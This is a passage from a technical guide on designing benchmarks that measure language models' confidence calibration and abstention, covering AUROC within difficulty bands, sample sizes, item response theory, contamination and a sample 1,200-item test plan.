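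| Graded difficulty | Discrimination, and whether confidence falls as questions get harder | None, if each level has its own score | Low where tables supply the probabilities, as in LifeEval; otherwise several models must attempt every item |
| Over-commitment traps alone | How often a model answers when it shouldn't | Always decline | Low, but somebody must confirm that no answer exists |
| Over-abstention traps alone | How often a model declines questions it could answer | Always answer | Low for the facts; finding out what each model knows takes repeated attempts |
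| Matched pairs | Telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones | None, if both responses must be right | Two keys per pair, and a check that only one detail differs |
| Ambiguous claims | Noticing ambiguity, or predicting people's judgements | Always ask for clarification, or always say that experts disagree | High: up to 100 votes per item, or a panel of specialists |

Training can push a model towards one of these strategies. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reports that versions of Llama 3 8B trained to abstain declined between 92% and almost 100% of the questions in three unanswerable sets. A model that declined everything would have scored 100%, so these figures can't show how much the training taught the models about the questions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model with 80% accuracy answers "yes" whenever it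 is asked if it knows the answer. Those replies would be right 80% of the time, even though they don't distinguish the questions the model can answer from the ones it can't.

Constant confidence can score better on calibration than more informative confidence, in practice as well as in theory. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, compared ways of correcting four models' stated confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one correction reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's ECE from 0.076 to 0.004. But it also reduced AUROC from 0.81 to 0.58, because it pulled the confidence scores towards the model's average accuracy.

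Some designers penalise models for reporting nearly the same confidence on every question. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) deducts up to 20 points when a model's confidence varies little and up to 10 more when its range is narrow. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost points this way after reporting 100% confidence on eleven of twelve factual questions and 95% on the other, although the grader marked only eight of its answers correct. But a model could avoid the deduction by varying its numbers at random, and Oliveira chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. AUROC is a better remedy because it rewards variation only when confidence tends to be higher on correct answers than on wrong ones.

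### Why very easy and impossible items reveal little

AUROC compares a model's right answers with its wrong ones. If a model always gets an item right, the evaluator can only compare those answers with errors on other items, which are usually harder. The model can then do well in the comparison just by recognising which question is easier. Items that a model never gets right have the same problem.

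*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the extreme case. Models had to say whether they had generated a word pair themselves or been given it. They recognised every pair they had generated, so the researchers calculated the AUROC of confidence only from the pairs the models had been given.

Errors can also be too obvious. Zhang and colleagues found that WebShop, a simulated shopping task, often printed the agent's reward in the transcript. A model that rated its confidence afterwards could read the result. The AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.95 on WebShop, compared with 0.72 on AppWorld, where failed attempts usually looked like successful ones.

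Suppose a test has 50 very easy items, 100 of medium difficulty and 50 impossible ones. Models D and E both get all the easy items right, half of the medium ones and none of the impossible ones. Both report 95% confidence on the easy items and 5% on the impossible ones. On the medium items, Model D always reports 50%. Model E reports 80% on 50 of them and gets 40 right, then reports 20% on the other 50 and gets 10 right.

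| Items in the test | AUROC, Model D | AUROC, Model E |
|---|---|---|
| 100 medium | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 100 medium, 50 easy, 50 impossible | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 100 medium, 200 easy, 200 impossible | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In the second row, each model has 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, which gives 10,000 comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one. Only 2,500 of these are between two medium items. Model D gives both answers the same confidence in all 2,500, which count as half, and gives the right answer higher confidence in the other 7,500, so its AUROC is 0.875. This is higher than most published values for factual questions, even though Model D's confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers on medium items at all. Adding more easy and impossible items makes the two models look almost identical.

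Recognising easy and impossible questions is still a useful ability. On a random sample of users' questions, AUROC over the whole sample measures how well the model's confidence would separate correct answers from wrong ones for those users. But AUROC depends on the mix of questions, and a designer can raise it by adding easy and impossible ones, without any change in the model.

### AUROC within bands of difficulty

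*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect is for real models. The researchers gave the same mathematics and science questions to five reasoning models hundreds of times and calculated each answer's certainty from the probabilities of its text. With one of their measures, AUROC averaged 0.80 over all answers, but only 0.58 when they compared right and wrong answers to the same question. They then dropped the questions that a model always or never got right and weighted the rest equally. Certainty now scored 0.67 at ranking questions by difficulty and 0.62 at ranking answers to the same question, a difference that chance could explain.

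Most calibration benchmarks collect one scored answer per question, so they can't compare answers to the same question. They can compare answers to questions of similar difficulty instead. If band $b$ contains $R_b$ right answers and $W_b$ wrong ones, and $A_b$ is the AUROC within that band, the combined score is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_b R_bW_bA_b}{\sum_b R_bW_b}$$

Each band's weight is proportional to its number of right–wrong comparisons. A band with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones has 475 comparisons, while one with 50 of each has 2,500. A band with no errors has none, so it doesn't affect the score. In the example above, only the medium band counts, so the scores are 0.50 for Model D and 0.80 for Model E whatever else the test contains.

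Zhang and colleagues used this method on nine benchmarks, grouping the items by how many of the other three models had solved them. For stated confidence, average AUROC fell from 0.77 over all items to 0.74 within groups. It fell much more on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems (0.85 to 0.75), and not at all on MMLU-Pro. Differences in difficulty therefore inflate AUROC far more on some question sets than on others, and a designer can't know which without checking.

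The bands must not depend on the answers that the evaluator scores, because a band of items that the model got right would contain no errors to compare. Sorting items by other models' results avoids this problem but misses difficulties peculiar to the model under test. Extra attempts by the same model can capture those. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that 100 attempts gave a stable success rate for each question. With 20 attempts, the standard error is at most 11 percentage points, which is small enough to place an item in one of three wide bands.

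*Pinocchio* (2026) uses a stricter version for systems that judge other models' answers. It keeps only the 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others didn't. A judge that used only the question would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each question, whereas Pinocchio averaged 0.73.

Even within a band, AUROC can depend on a few unusual replies. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68 although they gave the highest possible rating in 87% to 97% of their replies. Lower ratings this rare are of little use as warnings, so the benchmark should also publish how often the model used each confidence level.

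*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends a different remedy called meta-d′. It compares the information in a model's confidence ratings with the information the model had for the task itself, which makes strong and weak models easier to compare. The paper acknowledges that recent work has challenged whether meta-d′ is independent of task performance. Meta-d′ also applies only to tasks with two options, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* points out. Bands are cruder, but they work for free-text answers.

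### How many items a test needs

If a model's accuracy is $a$ on $N$ independent items, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

| Items | Margin at 80% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 |
| 100 | ±8 |
| 250 | ±5 |
| 500 | ±3.5 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 |

Cutting the margin in half takes four times as many items. The table applies to each part of a benchmark that has its own score, so a test of 1,000 items in ten categories has a margin of ±8 points in each category. Oliveira's test has 78 items in five tasks. On one 24-item task, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence and its accuracy was 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.80.

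The precision of an AUROC estimate depends more on the number of errors than on the number of items. With 300 items and a true AUROC of 0.75, the margin is about ±0.06 if the model makes 60 errors and ±0.10 if it makes 15. Detecting a difference in ECE can also require a large sample. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates that, for one question set, it takes about 750 labelled items to show that one version of a model has a lower ECE than another.

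### Related items and paired comparisons

These margins assume that the items are independent. Related items, such as paraphrases of one question or several questions about the same web page, reduce the effective sample size, as they do in forecasting. At worst, 50 questions in five wordings each give no more information than 50 independent items.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. The evaluator draws groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, and then calculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the paraphrases of a question as one group. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If so,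 a published margin of ±5 points should be between about ±8 and ±12.5.

Comparing two models on the same items removes some of the noise, because both models answer the same easy and hard questions. Suppose Model F gets 240 of 300 items right and Model G gets 220, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. If they had answered different items, the difference would have a standard error of 3.4 points and fall just short of statistical significance. But suppose they answered the same items, and both were right on 200, only F on 40, only G on 20, and neither on 40. Only the 60 items on which they differ affect the comparison, and the standard error falls to 2.6 points, which makes the difference statistically significant.

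Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that the difference needed to tell two models apart on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, depends on how they are compared. The models need to differ by about 11 points if the evaluator compares their overall scores, and by 8 points if the evaluator compares them item by item. If the evaluator also averages over many answers to each item, 2 to 4 points are enough. Averaging removes the noise from a model's varying answers, but it can't correct for an unlucky choice of items.

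The same approach works for calibration. The evaluator can subtract one model's squared error from the other's on each item and average the differences. For ECE and AUROC, which can't be calculated for a single item, the evaluator resamples the items and recalculates both models' scores on each resample. Terven and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for each of their main comparisons.

A leaderboard of eight models involves 28 pairwise comparisons. If all eight were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% significance level would still produce one or two false positives on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) therefore extends the paired method to many models. *evalci* (2026), a software library, runs every comparison and corrects for their number, so a researcher can't report only the favourable ones.

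### Item analysis and item response theory

Exam designers try out questions on a pilot group before using them, a practice called item analysis. For each question, they calculate the share of people who got it right and its item discrimination, or how well it separates stronger people from weaker ones. They usually drop questions that duplicate others or have low discrimination.

Item response theory turns this into a statistical model. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a language model with ability $\theta$ gets an item right is

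$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and $a$ is its item discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that an item is most useful for estimating a model's ability when its difficulty matches that ability, because the information it provides, $a^2P(1-P)$, is then highest. With $a=2$, the information is 1 for an item at the model's own level but only 0.07 for one that is two units easier.

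Researchers have used these methods mainly to shorten benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) discards items on which models score nearly the same, then looks for a small subset that reproduces the full score. The subset can be the same for every model, or an algorithm can choose each item based on the model's earlier answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that item discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks, so a few items contribute far more than the rest.

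Keeping only the most discriminating items is a good way to rank models by ability, but it can spoil a calibration benchmark. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) applied item response theory to MMLU. High-school politics and psychology were among the subjects with the highest item discrimination, and abstract algebra and college mathematics were among the lowest. Selecting MMLU items this way would therefore remove much of the mathematics.

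Suppose a test is half psychology and half mathematics, and a model reports 90% confidence on every item. It is right on 88% of the psychology items and 70% of the mathematics items, so it is 11 points overconfident overall. If selecting items by discrimination produces a shorter test that is 90% psychology, the same model looks less than 4 points overconfident. The shorter test may still rank models correctly, but it measures calibration on a different population of questions.

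Choosing each item to suit the model causes a similar problem. Every model would get about half of its items right, so the evaluator would lose the questions on which a model ought to be sure. The evaluator would also lose the advantage of paired comparison, because no two models would take the same test.

Estimates of item discrimination are also unreliable. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the theory to results from more than 100 models on tests translated into eleven languages. Difficulty was the most stable property across languages, and item discrimination was the least stable. The highest estimates in any one analysis are partly due to chance, so *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* takes the top 25 items from one fit and checks how much of their discrimination remains in a second. A designer with results from only eight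 models can't estimate discrimination well for any single item.

The standard formula also assumes that a better model has a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by allowing a model to do unexpectedly well or badly on particular items. This is closer to measuring calibration, where the evaluator wants to know whether a model is less confident on the items it is weak on.

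For a calibration benchmark, the most useful result of this analysis is therefore each item's difficulty, which the designer can use to group items into bands. Item discrimination can help identify faulty answer keys. If the strongest models fail an item that weak ones get right, the designer should check the key, then correct the item or remove it for a stated fault, rather than dropping every item with low discrimination.

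Outsiders can repeat the analysis only if the benchmark publishes each model's result on each item. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues released summary scores such as precision and recall. A public table of these results has 23 models and 31 "items", but each item is a score over many questions, so nobody can use the table to find a faulty question.

### Secrecy and renewal

A model that has seen an item and its answer in training will probably answer correctly and with high confidence, which makes its calibration look better than it is. Suppose a model is 85% confident and 70% accurate on new questions. If it has memorised a fifth of the benchmark and gives those answers with 99% confidence, its measured overconfidence falls from 15 points to 12. The memorised items also provide little information about discrimination, because the model always gets them right.

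Keeping questions private helps, but testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer, so the benchmark's operators need an agreement that the developer won't store the questions or train on them. New questions are a further safeguard, provided they really are new. Terven and colleagues excluded questions from earlier stages of their study, but they note that the test questions may still have been in the model's original training data.

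A designer who splits a benchmark into public and private sets should keep each group of similar questions in one set. Otherwise, developers could train on close copies of some of the private questions. Zhang and colleagues split MMLU-Pro at random into parts and found that 10.8% of the questions had a very close match in another part, although the matches hardly affected their own results.

Renewing the test makes scores from different years harder to compare, because the new items may be easier. If some items stay in the test each year, item response theory can place the old and new items on a common scale. New items should come from the same population by the same sampling rule, or differences between the questions will look like changes in the models.

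The private set should also include at least one unpublished trap format. For example, Liu and colleagues used maths problems with five kinds of fault, and a designer could publish examples of four and keep the fifth secret. Keeping the scoring rule secret is less useful. Oliveira left the exact cut-offs for flat confidence out of the paper to make gaming harder, but released them with the scoring code.

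### A plan for 1,200 items

The following plan is for a general-purpose test of factual answers. The sizes come from the margins above and the cost of each kind of answer key.

| Part | Items | Content | Scores to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random sample | 300 | Users' questions with short, checkable answers | Accuracy, signed gap, ECE, Brier score, AUROC |
| 2. Hard topics | 300 | Random questions from topics that pilot models get right about half the time | AUROC within bands, together with Part 1 |
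| 3. Matched groups | 300 | 75 groups of four, each with two answerable and two unanswerable questions | Share of pairs right, and both error rates |
| 4. Expert-judged claims | 150 | Explanations and advice from real model answers | Signed gap and AUROC |
| 5. Ambiguous and contested claims | 100 | 25 pairs of clear and ambiguous questions, 30 vague claims, 20 disputed claims | One score for each kind |
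| 6. Known probabilities | 50 | Random draws and questions based on life tables | Average squared gap from the true probability |

Only Part 1 supports a statement about calibration on ordinary short questions. At 80% accuracy, its margin of error is about ±4.5 points. Part 2 supplies more model errors without selecting individual questions for their difficulty.

The designer forms the bands by having six pilot models answer all 600 items in Parts 1 and 2. Items that two or fewer models get right go in the hardest band, items that three or four get right go in the middle band, and the rest go in the easiest. If the bands are equal in size and a model's accuracy in them is 35%, 65% and 90%, an AUROC of 0.70 within bands has a margin of error of about ±0.05.

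In Part 3, each of the five kinds of over-commitment trap gets 15 groups. The answerable questions, like the one about Olympic tug of war, should look as odd as the traps. Pairs also make the answer key easier to write. *Abstain-R1* found that paired problems led to better explanations of why a question had no answer, since the two versions show exactly what changed.

Parts 4 and 5 are smaller because their answer keys are expensive. At 75% accuracy, the margin for Part 4 is ±7 points, so it can detect only a large difference from Part 1. A second panel of experts should judge 50 of the Part 4 claims to check how reliable the first panel is. In Part 5, each vague claim needs about 100 votes. Specialists should disagree about half of the disputed claims, and the evidence should clearly settle the other half.

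Each item has labels for its part, topic, source, date, group, difficulty band and whether it is answerable, and each trap also has a label for its kind. A third person checks the answer keys of all 750 answerable items in the first three parts, because a threshold of 90% leaves little room for faulty keys.

Replies also need labels, with explicit rules for hedged answers. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) counts "Most likely red" as an answer. The grader that Kirichenko and colleagues used for AbstentionBench could count that reply as an abstention because it expresses uncertainty. This plan counts it as an answer and uses the stated confidence to record the doubt. Terven and colleagues audited 150 replies to check their automatic grading. An audit of that size would estimate a 5% error rate to within about 3.5 percentage points.

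Every model first answers all the items with no option to abstain. On the 900 items in Parts 1 to 3, it states both the probability that the question has an answer and the probability that its answer is right. It then sees those 900 items again in three separate sessions where it may abstain, with an announced threshold of 50% in one, 75% in another and 90% in the third. This takes 3,900 replies. To find out which abstentions were excessive, the evaluator collects 20 forced answers to each of 200 randomly chosen answerable items, which adds 4,000 replies.

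For the threshold runs, Terven and colleagues' scoring rule is convenient. It multiplies the points in the earlier penalty scheme by $1-t$, so a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. The average score is then

$$\text{share of questions answered}\times(\text{accuracy of those answers}-t)$$

A model that answers 60% of the questions and gets 85% of those right scores +0.06 at a threshold of 75% and −0.03 at 90%. A model that answers only 24% of the questions, all correctly, also scores +0.06 at 75%. The report should therefore give the share answered and the error rate as well as the score. It shouldn't combine the six parts into a total.

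The test starts with 400 public items and 800 private ones, and about a third of each part is public. Each year, the designer retires the public items, publishes 400 of the private ones and writes 400 replacements. Parts 1 and 2 have 200 public and 400 private items, so a difference in accuracy of about 7 points between the public and private items would be a sign that a model has trained on the public ones.

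Before testing any model, the designer should run the simple strategies through the scoring code. Always answering should get none of the pairs in Part 3 right. With 80% accuracy on Part 1, it should score +0.05 at a threshold of 75% and −0.10 at 90%. Always declining should also get no pairs right, and it should score zero at every threshold. Always stating 60% confidence should give an AUROC of 0.5 in every band. If any of these strategies scores well on discrimination, the designer has to change the items or the scoring rule.
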